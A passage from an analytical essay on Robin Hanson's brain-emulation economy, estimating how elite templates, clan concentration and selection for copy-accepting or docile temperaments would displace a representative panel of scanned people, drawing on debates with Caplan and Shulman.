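If each clan has to pay for its own expansion, its growth rate depends on its productivity. Suppose that early on, before wages have fallen far, an elite worker earns three times the cost of her hardware, and every clan spends its whole surplus on more computers. The elite worker's surplus is then twice the cost of her hardware.

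If the elite worker is 7% more productive than Ana, the panel's worker, Ana earns 2.8 and has a surplus of 1.8, so her clan grows 10% more slowly than the elite worker's. If the elite worker is 50% more productive, Ana's clan grows half as fast. At the productivity ratio of 2.1 from Hanson's figures, Ana earns about 1.43 and has a surplus of 0.43. Her clan then grows 79% more slowly, and the elite take half the market in about 13 months. An average member of the panel earns 0.67 and cannot pay for the computer he already has.

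This assumes wages stay constant, but more copies would push them down. Once an elite worker earned less than 2.1 times the cost of her hardware, Ana's clan would start to shrink. A growth difference of only 10% is therefore plausible for a clan nearly as good as its rivals, or for a short period of high wages, but not for most of the panel.

### When investors pay for the copies

Outside investors can pay for a clan's growth. Hanson argued in 1994 that investors with foresight would make selection among uploads faster than ordinary biological evolution, because they would look for the candidates most likely to repay a loan. A pension fund could pay for a million copies of Ana's rival within a day of first hearing of her, and some of the money might come from the panel's own savings.

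Suppose that every newly built computer runs an elite template, and the number of computers doubles each month. After one month, half of all workers are copies of elite templates. The share rises to three-quarters after two months and 99.9% after ten, without anyone on the panel losing a job. In the earlier calculation, a panel with no growth kept half the jobs for ten months only because the elite clans started very small.

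Existing jobs might also turn over quickly. Because most workers would be short-lived copies, an employer could switch templates the next morning without dismissing anyone, just by no longer making copies of Ana.

Training would delay this only briefly. The first emulations would have to learn alongside human colleagues, but once most colleagues run a thousand times faster than humans, five years of training would take less than two days.

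These periods are short in calendar time but would be long for emulations. Hanson suggests in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that typical emulations may experience millennia before the era ends, so panel members who saw a ten-month displacement begin would have retired well before it was over. Human legislators would experience only ten months, about as long as some parliaments take to pass one law.

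Investors might still hesitate to put all their money into a new template. Nobody knows how a newly scanned person will behave after fifty subjective years of tax law, or whether a million copies of her will all make the same mistake. Investors would probably try a small number of copies first, and during that trial the panel would keep growing and building its own record.

### The advantage of being scanned first

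Delays like these would strengthen the first-mover advantage that Hanson described in 1994, which rested on costly scans, experience and a proven record.

The cost of scanning matters less as the market grows. At the earlier figure of $100,000 in hardware for one working career, an elite lawyer who is 2.1 times as productive as Ana can do Ana's career's worth of work for about $48,000, which saves $52,000. If scanning the elite lawyer costs $1 billion, the savings cover it after about 19,000 such careers' worth of work. In an economy with billions of emulated workers, many professions would be large enough to recover that cost.

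Finding a better worker than Ana costs more if investors can't predict who will be productive before scanning them. If they had to scan 1,000 people at $1 billion each to find someone 1.7 times as productive as Ana, they would need about 24 million careers' worth of work to recover the money. Ana might then keep her place in tax law in a small country, or in some other field too narrow to justify the search. But she would lose this protection as scanning became cheaper and markets grew, and an economy that doubles monthly would be 64 times as large in six months.

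The panel's experience protects it less than it seems to, because the fast hardware that lets the first uploads gain experience also lets latecomers catch up. Hanson expects emulations to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more. A person scanned at 25 and run at a thousand times human speed would reach 50 in about nine days. If the early machines were slow, the newcomer might need years, and the panel's lead in experience would matter much more.

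The record is harder to catch up with, because it grows only as fast as courts and clients in the outside world act. Hanson also thought that large numbers of standardized workers could have a special advantage in building a reputation in trades like contract law. In his later book, the most common clans know each other well and discriminate against less common ones. If the panel's clans were the common ones when the elite arrived, they would benefit from habit.

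Shulman describes another possible source of advantage, in which an operator tries different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies of one person, keeps the copies that do best, and repeats the process from there. Some discoveries would work for anyone, and the elite could adopt them on arrival, but others would depend on the quirks of one brain. If several months of such experiments had more than doubled Ana's output through methods that worked only on her, a newcomer with 2.1 times her original talent would no longer be ahead. The newcomer's owners could start their own experiments, though, and it is unclear how much of the improvement would be specific to one brain.

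All of these advantages protect panel members against outsiders. Everyone on the panel is scanned at about the same time, so being early gives Budi no advantage over Ana. Experience, reputation and experiments favor whoever has been copied most, because a clan with a million workers has a longer record and can spread the cost of an experiment over more of them. Employers who are reluctant to leave a familiar lawyer for a stranger would stay with Ana.

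Ana, the best of the panel's 1,000 members, is 3.24 standard deviations above the average member, which makes her about 2.1 times as productive. The world's best person has almost exactly the same lead over her. Even if scanning were so expensive that no outsider ever entered the market, an average member competing with Ana would cover only about 47% of his hardware cost.

A larger panel would not solve this. With a million members, the panel's best worker could cover 70% of her hardware cost when competing with the world's best, so a moderate first-mover advantage might make up the difference. But she would be about 3.1 times as productive as the average member of her own panel, who could then cover only 32% of his costs when competing with her. In Hanson's 1994 forecast, the early uploads win, but "the first few dozen" of them do almost all the work. On a panel of 1,000, that would leave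 more than 900 members with very little work.

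## Why the forecast stops at a few hundred clans

Hanson expects a few hundred large clans, but competition could concentrate work much further. If one versatile person were the best worker for most tasks, that person's clan could do most of the world's work. When Horgan asked him in *When Simulations Replace Reality* whether he yearned to be an emulation, Hanson answered that he was already too old to have a chance of starting one of the large clans.

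Hanson arrives at the figure of a few hundred mainly by comparing clans with consumer brands. It does not follow from the model of wages and copying. The comparison matters for a representative panel because whatever keeps the number of clans from falling to one might also keep some panel members employed.

### Power laws

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the sizes of families, cities, nations and firms. He describes them with power laws, in which the number of groups larger than some size x falls as a fixed power of x:

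**number of groups larger than x ∝ 1 ÷ x^p**

Hanson calls p the tail power. If p is two, groups twice as large are a quarter as common, and most people belong to small groups. If p is one, groups twice as large are half as common, so groups of 1,000 to 2,000 people have as many members in total as groups of one to two million. If p is below one, most people belong to the largest groups.

The table applies this to 1,000 clans whose sizes follow a power law exactly.

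| Tail power | Largest clan's share | Share of the 10 largest | Share of the 300 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 8% | 54% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 84% |
| 1/2 | 61% | 94% | 99.9% |

Hanson puts the tail power at about 1.4 for personal wealth and at one for today's cities, nations and firms. He argues that clans could be more concentrated than that, and cites supermarkets and sports shops as examples where the tail power is below one.

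### The brand data

In *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (2006), Kohli and Sah studied 506 brands in 48 food categories and 665 brands in 43 sporting-goods categories. The food data cover one large urban market in the southwestern United States from 1993 to 1995, and the sporting-goods data cover the whole country in 1999.

Hanson reports that 83% of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate had a tail power below one, and that no brand had more than 75% of its market. Neither figure appears in the published paper, but its estimates for food point the same way. Kohli and Sah fit this formula to each category:

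**market share = A × (a + rank)^−b**

A larger b means that shares fall faster from one rank to the next. Hanson's tail power is roughly 1 ÷ b, so it falls as b rises. In 44 of the 48 food categories, b is above one and the tail power is below one. In 17 of those 44, Kohli and Sah capped b at 10 because higher values barely improved the fit. For those 17, a simpler rule in which each brand sells a constant fraction of what the next larger one sells works about as well. Without them, b is above one in 27 of 31 categories.

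A low tail power does not always mean that one brand dominates. In one category of 21 brands, b is 3.35, so the tail power is only about 0.3, but a is almost 17, which flattens the top of the curve. On the fitted curve, the leading brand has about 15% of the 21 brands' total sales, and the top five have just over half.

The data also leave out every brand with less than 1% of its market. If 1,000 clans had equal shares, each would have 0.1%, so a study with the same cutoff would miss all of them. The brand data are good evidence of how the leading brands divide a market, but they cannot rule out that many tiny brands also survive.

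### From brands to clans

Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, just as a few firms dominate each product category. But this gives the number of clans per occupation, not in the whole economy. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification lists 867 detailed occupations. If three clans led each one, there would be about 2,600 leading positions. To fill them all, 300 clans would have to lead an average of almost nine occupations each, and 1,000 clans would have to lead between two and three.

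A few brands dominate each category, yet the tail power for all firms is near one. Hanson infers from this that categories vary greatly in size and that firms do badly when they try to handle too many of them. If clans have the same problem, the economy would have many more clans than the few hundred forecast.

Training has the opposite effect. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that training has an efficient scale, at which copies of one intensively trained emulation do a whole range of related tasks. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay about an imagined world of biological clones, adds that clans would settle into occupations over many lifetimes, because members of a clan that already does a job are cheaper to recruit and train for it.

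Reputation also favors large clans. A clan could organize itself so that its members succeed or fail together, unlike people who share a surname, who mostly succeed or fail separately. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson expects clans to regulate their members' behavior and be legally liable for it. An employer who hires an unfamiliar copy of Ana would then have some protection if the copy cheats.

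Finally, people may prefer to work with types they know. Hanson thinks there might be large advantages to being one of the few hundred types that most people know well, much as foragers knew everyone in their band and were wary of strangers. Of his reasons, only this one directly supports a figure of a few hundred. That figure depends on how many personalities someone can get to know, which he doesn't measure.

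### How far familiarity alone would go

*Market Shares* (Sah and Kohli, 2004) explains its brand data with a model in which the chance that a customer buys a brand is proportional to the number of its units already sold. Suppose employers choose among clans in this way, and 1,000 equally able panel members start with one job each. After many new jobs, the 100 largest clans would on average hold about a third of all jobs, the smallest 500 about 15%, and the largest clan only about 0.75%.

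So familiarity alone would make the panel very unequal, with luck determining which clans did well, but it would not reduce the panel to a few hundred members.

Familiarity could also slow an elite template who arrives late. Kohli and Sah cite earlier work on anti-ulcer drugs and some packaged goods, in which a brand's share fell with the square root of its order of entry, so the fourth brand got half the share of the first. But in passages from his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson draws only a weak conclusion from brand loyalty. People stay loyal to brands for a long time, but clans that buy collectively would be better informed, and better-informed buyers are less attached to brands. An employer choosing a template for a million jobs would have even more reason to check the alternatives.

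Real groups of people may be a better comparison for clans than brands are. Kerr and Mandorff (2015), in *Social Networks, Ethnicity, and Entrepreneurship*, found that self-employed Korean immigrants in the United States cluster in dry cleaning at 34 times the rate of other immigrants. For motels run by Gujarati-speaking Indians, the ratio is 108. Smaller and more isolated groups concentrate more. This supports Hanson's expectation that clans will specialize, but it also suggests that small clans could survive by holding one trade each. Hanson expects larger clans to supply mass labor markets and smaller ones to serve niches more often.

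### The largest clans

Hanson expects that probably no clan will hold more than a third of the total, but he does not derive this limit. If the tail power were 1/2 even for the largest clans, the largest of 1,000 clans would have 61% of the total. A tail power of about 0.7 would give it a third, but the brand data give no reason to choose that value for a whole economy.

The limit would not stop the leading clans from growing. In *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital. He gives three reasons:

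- Clans will find more useful tweaks to their minds.
- Employers will learn which clans are best at which jobs.
- Each clan's capital will drift up or down at random.

Random drift can produce concentration even when clans are equally talented. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2009) includes random growth among the mechanisms that generate power laws. Clans that happen to do well early have more capital to earn returns on, so the gaps tend to widen.

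Hanson's forecast therefore has very uneven support. Kohli and Sah found that a few brands often lead a product category, but Hanson assumes only by analogy that clans will divide occupations in the same way. The total of a few hundred, the limit of a third and the slow rise of the top clans are informed guesses, and his book's alternative scenarios include a much larger number of viable clans.

### Different tasks and different best workers

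If each task goes to whoever does it best, the number of clans depends on how often the same person is best at several tasks. Hanson made this point against Shulman's suggestion that many brief copies of one central emulation could do all the work of a group. He wrote that the emulation that is best on average over many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best one for that task. The group also could not easily merge what its copies had learned in different jobs back into a single mind.

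We can use the figures from the last section to estimate the best specialist's advantage over the best all-rounder. Suppose an economy has many tasks, and the correlation between a person's abilities at any two of them is 0.5. The best specialist among 10 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean at her task, while the best all-rounder is only about 4.5 above the mean at each task. At 0.235 log points per standard deviation, the specialist does about 55% more work on the same hardware, so one clan would have great difficulty taking over every task.

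But this does not help the panel much. Its best member at any given task is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the all-rounder would still do about 35% more work than the panel's specialist at that task. Niches would protect the panel only in fields too small to justify scanning a rival.

### Teams and ways of thinking

Hanson expects work teams whose members are similar in traits such as age but differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. Employers would want these differences because they help a team catch more mistakes. Suppose Ana finds 90% of the flaws in a contract. A second copy of Ana, with the same training, will mostly miss the same 10%. A weaker lawyer who finds only 80% of flaws, but whose mistakes are unrelated to Ana's, would be a better second reader because the two together would miss only 2%.

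Lu Hong and Scott Page made a more general case in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated workers searching for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each worker had three step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11, and moved whenever one of those steps led to a higher number. When one worker got stuck, the next started from the same spot. Teams of ten randomly chosen workers did about two points better, on a scale of 100, than teams of the ten best. The best workers tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

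Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. Its "best" team in effect consists of copies of the single best worker, who all get stuck where she does, and its assumptions guarantee that someone in a large enough random team can always find an improvement from there. The objection is serious if the theorem is meant to describe ordinary hiring, where nobody can fill a team with clones, but an employer in an emulation economy might do just that.

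Thompson's criticism of the simulation applies more directly to emulations. The numbers on the circle are random, so a worker who does well on one circle has learned almost nothing useful for the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues repeated the exercise with smoother patterns, where skill carries over between problems, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They found that teams of the best workers could then win. Law and auditing are probably more like the smooth patterns, since people who have handled many contracts are usually better at the next one.

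Neither version gives an employer a reason to choose team members by lottery. With ten billion people to choose from, employers can look for workers who are both excellent and different from Ana. A panel member would be worth hiring only if they differed from her in a way that no better worker did.

### Creative work

Variety should matter most in research, where a million people with the same idea are not much more useful than one. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible approaches, and Ana's habits of mind lead her to consider 300. More copies of Ana will work through those 300 faster but never try the other 700. If each additional clan considers its own random 300, two clans cover 510 approaches and ten clans cover about 970.

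In this example, almost all the benefit comes from the first ten clans. If each mind could consider only 1% of the approaches, it would take about 300 clans to cover 95% of them. So creative work could support anything from a few clans to several hundred, depending on how narrow individual minds are. Nobody knows how narrow a researcher's thinking would be if they could spend centuries on one problem.

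Hanson predicts faster and better innovation, mostly through many small improvements that workers make on the job. Caplan asked on Econlib why the similarity of the innovators would not reverse that pattern if emulations descend from so few humans.

Hanson can answer part of this. Copies in different jobs have different experiences, and small improvements often depend on knowing one workplace well. He also thinks lower product variety would help innovations spread, since an improvement to one design would reach more users. In his scenario, innovation also contributes less to growth than it does now.

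But he still thinks innovation matters a lot, and in his reply to Shulman he argued that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce it. Caplan's objection is therefore a real problem for the prediction of rapid innovation, but a smaller one for the prediction of rapid growth. If the largest clans ran short of new ideas, investors would have a reason to look for unusual people with promising ideas and scan them, whether or not they were on the panel.

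### Shared errors and second suppliers

Copies share blind spots as well as talents. Suppose each template has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding some point of law so badly that all its contracts are void. If Ana's clan writes every contract, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. If ten clans write a tenth each, there is almost a 10% chance that at least a tenth of the contracts fail, but practically no chance that all of them do.

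A client with a single contract faces the same 1% risk in both cases. The client therefore has little reason to pay more for an unusual lawyer, even though a simultaneous failure could ruin insurers and fill the courts. Market competition would preserve less variety than the economy as a whole needs.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) describes a related problem. In its model, firms rank job applicants either with a shared algorithm or with separate, less accurate evaluations. The algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, yet the firms can make worse hires overall when they all use it, because they lose the benefit of independent judgments. This can happen without a sudden disaster. Employers who all relied on Ana's clan to judge job candidates could have the same problem.

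A large employer has more reason to pay for variety, because it bears more of the loss when a clan's members all fail in the same way. It may also worry that a clan with no competitors will raise its price. The cheapest way to guard against these risks is usually to hire the second-best clan as well. With Hanson's figures, that clan produces about 3.5% less than the leader on the same hardware, so giving it a fifth of the work would raise total hardware costs by about 0.7%. Giving that fifth to the panel's best worker instead would raise them by about 22%, because the leader does 2.1 times as much on the same hardware.

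### Useful variety and representative variety

All of these forces preserve differences that somebody will pay for, but a panel that mirrors humanity also has to preserve differences that nobody will pay for.

Suppose that years of dealing with dishonest middlemen have made Budi suspicious of invoices that look too tidy, and he catches forgeries that every copy of Ana misses. A firm that uses Ana's clan for most audits might still find it profitable to run a few copies of Budi as a second check, even though he is slower.

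Budi also speaks Javanese. Tens of millions of people do, so a fair lottery of 1,000 people would probably draw several speakers. But if the firm's clients all write in English, Budi earns nothing extra for speaking Javanese. If some clients do want Javanese, one copy of Ana can learn it and the clan can copy her. The workforce may then include Javanese speakers but nobody who grew up speaking it.

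Even Budi's suspicion does not make his own place secure. Once employers know that suspicion is valuable, investors can search the world for someone better at catching forgeries. They also have no reason to keep the proportion of suspicious people found in humanity, because one clan can do all the checking.

Selection could even preserve extremes while removing ordinary people. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* simulates a trait in a million people who each produce 100 clones. The clones varied about 23% less than the originals. When only people at least 0.35 standard deviations above or below the average produced clones, variation fell by only 12%. The selected population was more diverse by this measure, even though its founders included nobody from the middle of the range, where about 270 members of a representative panel of 1,000 would be.

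## Which values and temperaments the market would favor

Even if all 1,000 members of the panel could do every job equally well, employers would prefer some of them, because people differ in what they will accept. One member might agree to a million copies of herself on subsistence pay, while another might want no copies and a month off every summer. A lottery would capture this variety fairly well at the start, but employers' preferences could then remove it from the workforce.

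### Traits that win work

The lowest wage a person will accept affects an employer's costs as directly as ability does. Suppose Ana will work for the cost of her hardware, and an equally good lawyer insists on 10% more. To compete with Ana, the second lawyer would have to be 10% more productive. With Hanson's implied spread of 0.235 log points per standard deviation, that takes an extra 0.4 standard deviations of ability. If she insisted on twice the hardware cost, she would need about three extra standard deviations, roughly the lead that the best of 600 people has over the average person.

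Willingness to be copied limits a clan's share of the market. If Ana allows only 100 copies of herself and employers want 10,000 lawyers, other people will fill the remaining jobs. Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves would make up less of the population and hold less of the wealth.

Many tasks take a few hours and leave the worker with nothing worth remembering. In *Book Review*, his review of Hanson's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a hospital that lets one emulated surgeon have a good night's sleep and saves that state. The hospital starts each shift with a new copy of the rested surgeon and deletes that copy when it gets tired. A surgeon who refused to let copies end would need up to three times as much hardware per hour of work, once her rest is counted. She would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations more able to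 make up for that.

Hanson compared the end of such a copy to forgetting what happened at a party because you were too drunk, and he expected selection to favor people who see it that way. His *Ems Like Alters?* argues more generally that whatever attitudes best support a clan's productivity will come to dominate, including a cavalier attitude to ending lives.

Long hours help a clan whose members do rest, because it pays for their computers around the clock. If a computer costs $12 an hour, someone who works 12 hours a day costs $24 per hour of work, and someone who works eight costs $36. Fatigue limits this saving. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour of work therefore requires about six minutes of rest, and a worker who refuses to stop gets less done.

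A person who loves leisure could still do well if she accepted short-lived copies. Alexander describes an employer who keeps the original on vacation, makes a thousand copies every morning, has them work for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant vacation, though 99.9% of the emulations are working at any moment.

Patience matters because copies cost money. Suppose two clans could each double their capital every month by reinvesting everything, but one spends enough to slow its growth by a tenth. After a year, the thriftier clan has about 2.3 times as much capital to spend on computers. Hanson expected selection to favor the values that bring a lineage the highest long-term financial return. Selection would preserve leisure that keeps people productive but eliminate "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

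Loyal families of copies would find it easier to borrow money to make more copies. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to an upload if any other copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, so a single dishonest copy could leave all the others unable to borrow. He expected some families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

### The few with the most extreme values

Hanson conceded in 1994 that few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages. If the mix of values stayed the same, wages would stop falling well above that level, but copying changes the mix. Each time the wage drops, the people who refuse to work for it stop making copies, while those who accept it continue. He concluded that the dominant values would soon be "those of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values", meaning the people willing to do a given amount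 of work for the least money. After that, the dominant values could change only as fast as individuals' values drift with age or adjust to hardship.

But he added that people who copy themselves wildly, just because they like having lots of copies, lose in the long run. Suppose a clan has saved $1 million and runs 1,000 copies at a wage that falls $1 an hour short of their hardware cost. It will be broke after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and will have to shut copies down. A clan that stopped copying when the wage fell to the hardware cost will still have its savings and can expand when demand recovers. So the market favors people who are willing to keep making copies until another would no longer pay for itself.

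Suppose the panel mirrors humanity's attitudes exactly, and 5% of people would accept unlimited copying at subsistence pay. On a panel of 1,000, that is 50 people. The other 950 refuse to be copied at all, but each keeps one job. Everyone is equally able, and the number of jobs doubles each month.

| Months | Total jobs | Jobs held by the 950 who refuse | Share held by the 50 who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
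| 0 | 1,000 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 950 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 950 | 76% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 950 | 88% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 950 | 98.5% |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 950 | 99.98% |

This assumes that the 950 keep their original jobs. If they also refused to work for subsistence pay, they would lose those jobs once wages fell that far, and the 50 would supply every worker.

A softer refusal would only delay this. If each of the 950 allowed 1,000 workers in their clan, they would hold about 23% of all jobs after a year, but less than 0.01% after two.

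Selecting for willingness to be copied could also change how common other values are, even if employers cared nothing about them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 panel members are religious, but only 20 of the 50 who accept copying are, perhaps because many believers think a copy would have no soul. If those 50 clans grow equally, the religious share of the workforce falls from 80% to about 40%.

The wish to have children could decline in a similar way. Hanson thought it might be the hardest value to change in uploads, but that raising children would usually be a poor investment for them because adults can offer new perspectives more cheaply. People content never to raise a child would have an advantage.

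### Investors who look for the right temperament

Investors and employers could choose willing people from the start, rather than wait for unwilling clans to fall behind. Hanson expected investors looking for reliable borrowers to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Alexander worries that in a world with few regulations, an employer could ignore the moral horror of 99% of the population and copy the 1% who don't mind.

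Investors would give up little ability by being so selective. The next table uses the same bell curve and 0.235 figure as before, and assumes that temperament is unrelated to ability.

| People with the right temperament | Candidates among ten billion | Best candidate (standard deviations above the mean) | Output compared with the best of all ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 billion | 6.4 | 100% |
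| 1 in 20 | 500 million | 5.95 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 5.7 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 5.3 | 77% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 3.85 | 55% |

An investor who insists on a temperament found in one person in 100 loses only about 15% of output. The most able person in that group, working for subsistence pay, is a better bargain than the most able person alive working for 20% more. Insisting on a very rare temperament reduces output much more, so an employer would need a strong reason to require one found in only one person in a million.

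Employers might also try to change people after scanning them. In 1994 Hanson raised the possibility of using the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and rerunning each experiment from the same starting point until something worked. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to make it unnecessary.

Alexander thinks such changes are likely. Employers could apply the equivalent of stimulants to just the brain regions that control attention, or take control of a worker's reward centers. He imagines workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except the task in front of them.

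Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that such workers would probably not be the most productive. Breaks improve output even in motivated people, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. The reply is convincing for a manager or a researcher, who has to notice problems that nobody assigned, but less so for a copy that audits invoices for three hours and then ends, since it has no career to build and little time to use a new idea.

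### Would employers choose the most docile people?

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in his review of Hanson's book why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson bases his predictions about emulations largely on how ordinary humans behave, so Caplan argued that if the templates were that unusual, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

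Caplan argues over several posts that most people will not see emulations as human, so the law will not protect them. He also expects that humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in. Without moral or legal barriers, Caplan (2016) argues, owners' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would be that they don't know what each worker can do. In an example from his reply to Hanson, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the workforce to carry out the threat.

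Copying removes that obstacle. The owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and hold all later copies to the same standard. But frightening people into obeying still takes resources, and Caplan (2016) points out that owners save these if the workers are docile to begin with. He expects a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He also doubts that they would be conscious, so he does not regard this as a bad outcome. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the similar possibility that working minds will be much like slaves and that selection will favor those who like it.

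The argument that the market would favor docility does not depend on slavery. A firm whose workers are free to leave would still save money with people who never quit, complain or ask for a raise. The argument also doesn't require docile people to be common, since a few hundred templates could supply the whole market.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied in how submissive they are and how long they work. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand these people by analogy with ourselves, and he thinks we could understand somewhat more submissive emulations the same way.

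Hanson also questioned whether docile people are productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and that none of the many productivity studies he had read for the book suggested that robot-like people do best in modern jobs. In *The Future of Slavery*, he noted that the five-factor model, the standard way psychologists describe personality, groups docility under passivity, which goes mainly with neuroticism, but also with agreeableness and low openness to new experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs, and neurotic people tend to be less productive.

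The same post argues that slavery works badly for complex jobs, where motivation matters, and that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016, a different author with a similar name) objects that some of the post's historical claims are wrong.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson stressed that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would volunteer because they expected decent treatment, or someone would kill them against their will. The need for volunteers protects emulations less than it seems to because, as Hanson notes, copies of one enslaved emulation could fill the whole market for slaves if the law allowed slavery.

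Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would select whatever combination of people, training and organization produces the most. They disagree about how docility affects output. Caplan assumes that employers could get obedience without losing much initiative or judgment. Hanson assumes that obedience conflicts with those qualities, and his evidence comes from workers who are free to quit.

The personality research is weak evidence against Caplan, because it describes averages. Even if most docile people are anxious and incurious, a few are calm and brilliant, and investors could search ten billion people for them. Hanson's point about today's most productive people has a similar weakness. Those people usually had to find their own projects and win over backers, but an employer could do much of this for an emulation. A gifted person who never promotes herself might therefore have an ordinary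 career today and still make an excellent template.

Caplan's best example, that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly in fear of execution, also has problems. Stalin needed them for their physics, whether or not they were docile. If fear can get such good work out of capable people, employers have less need to look for docile ones, who would save them only what they would have spent on threats.

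Supervision is another difficulty. The blogger Peter McCluskey commented on Caplan's post that a human owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the emulations' time, about as often as shipowners saw sailors on the longest voyages. The owner could appoint emulated overseers who run at the same speed, but overseers need initiative and judgment.

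Caplan's prediction therefore seems most plausible for short tasks that are easy to measure, while Hanson's seems more plausible for managers, researchers and anyone else who works for years without close supervision. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson adds that low wages, fast growth and short-lived copies do not depend much on how docile emulations are, at least within the usual human range. But under either prediction, a panel that mirrored humanity's temperaments would not stay representative. Employers would pass over its independent members if Caplan is right, and those who dislike hard work even if Hanson is right.

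### Superorganisms

In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues that competition would go further than selecting for docility and would produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice individual members for shared aims.

Shulman starts with the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. An operator could save an emulation's state at regular intervals and find the moment when she was most productive, perhaps after a good night's sleep and before she got bored. The operator would start a fresh copy from that state for every short task and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy could first learn the material, and the operator would then save its state and start a new copy from there for each part of the work.

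This requires copies that accept deletion. So do the large teaching experiments described earlier, which keep the best performers and delete the rest. Emulations who cared mainly about their own survival would prefer to escape. In a 2008 post, summarized by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, Shulman warned that slightly better models would displace older ones, who would resent their eviction and might be dangerous.

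Operators would test emulations for loyalty. They could use psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Once a saved state had passed, every copy made from it would start with the same loyalties, and deleting each copy after a limited time would keep those loyalties from drifting. The productivity gained from loyalty would then let a group of these copies outbid self-concerned emulations for computers.

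Loyalty would also make clan contracts less vulnerable to a single defector who undercuts everyone else. Loyal copies would avoid copying themselves too much, so the group could recover its training costs without relying on courts.

Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman acknowledges that this is weaker than accepting deletion while a sibling copy lives on. Others might hold a narrow view of survival but be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If Ana is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

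Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, which pushed resources toward efficient users without requiring shared values. Emulations have the further advantage of being able to agree to the terms of a copy's life before it exists. The copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay. Hanson expected some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

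He also thought that making minds more devoted would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams. A superorganism would still need property rights to protect it from theft and enslavement by other clans. Once those rights existed, applying them among its own members would take little extra effort.

The two theories differ little in practice for copies that live an hour, because such a copy remembers agreeing to its terms that morning and has hardly had time to change its mind. Both theories have more trouble with copies that work for years. Under Hanson's, someone must enforce the contract against a worker who has come to want to live. Under Shulman's, the operator can restore the loyal version from a saved state, but this erases everything the copy has learned since.

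The theories differ more in how many people they would rule out. Hanson's employers need templates who will keep a bargain even when it ends their lives, while Shulman's operators need templates who would die for the group without any bargain. If 50 members of the panel fit Hanson's description and only five fit Shulman's, ten times as many of the original clans could stay in business under Hanson's theory, though at least 950 could not under either.

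## What existing markets in copied originals show

Nobody has sold the work of a copied person, so Hanson's forecast has no direct test. But dairy farmers, software buyers and opinion researchers already choose among originals that are cheap to copy. Their choices give some idea of how concentrated such markets become, how quickly, and whether anyone pays to keep variety.

### Two bulls and most of a breed

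Artificial insemination lets one bull father tens of thousands of calves. Breeding companies sell the semen, and farmers choose bulls from a catalog. Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows* describes the key figure, lifetime net merit, as the money a farmer can expect to earn over the offspring's life by choosing one bull over another. When thousands of farmers each look for the most profitable bull, they can wipe out a lineage without meaning to.

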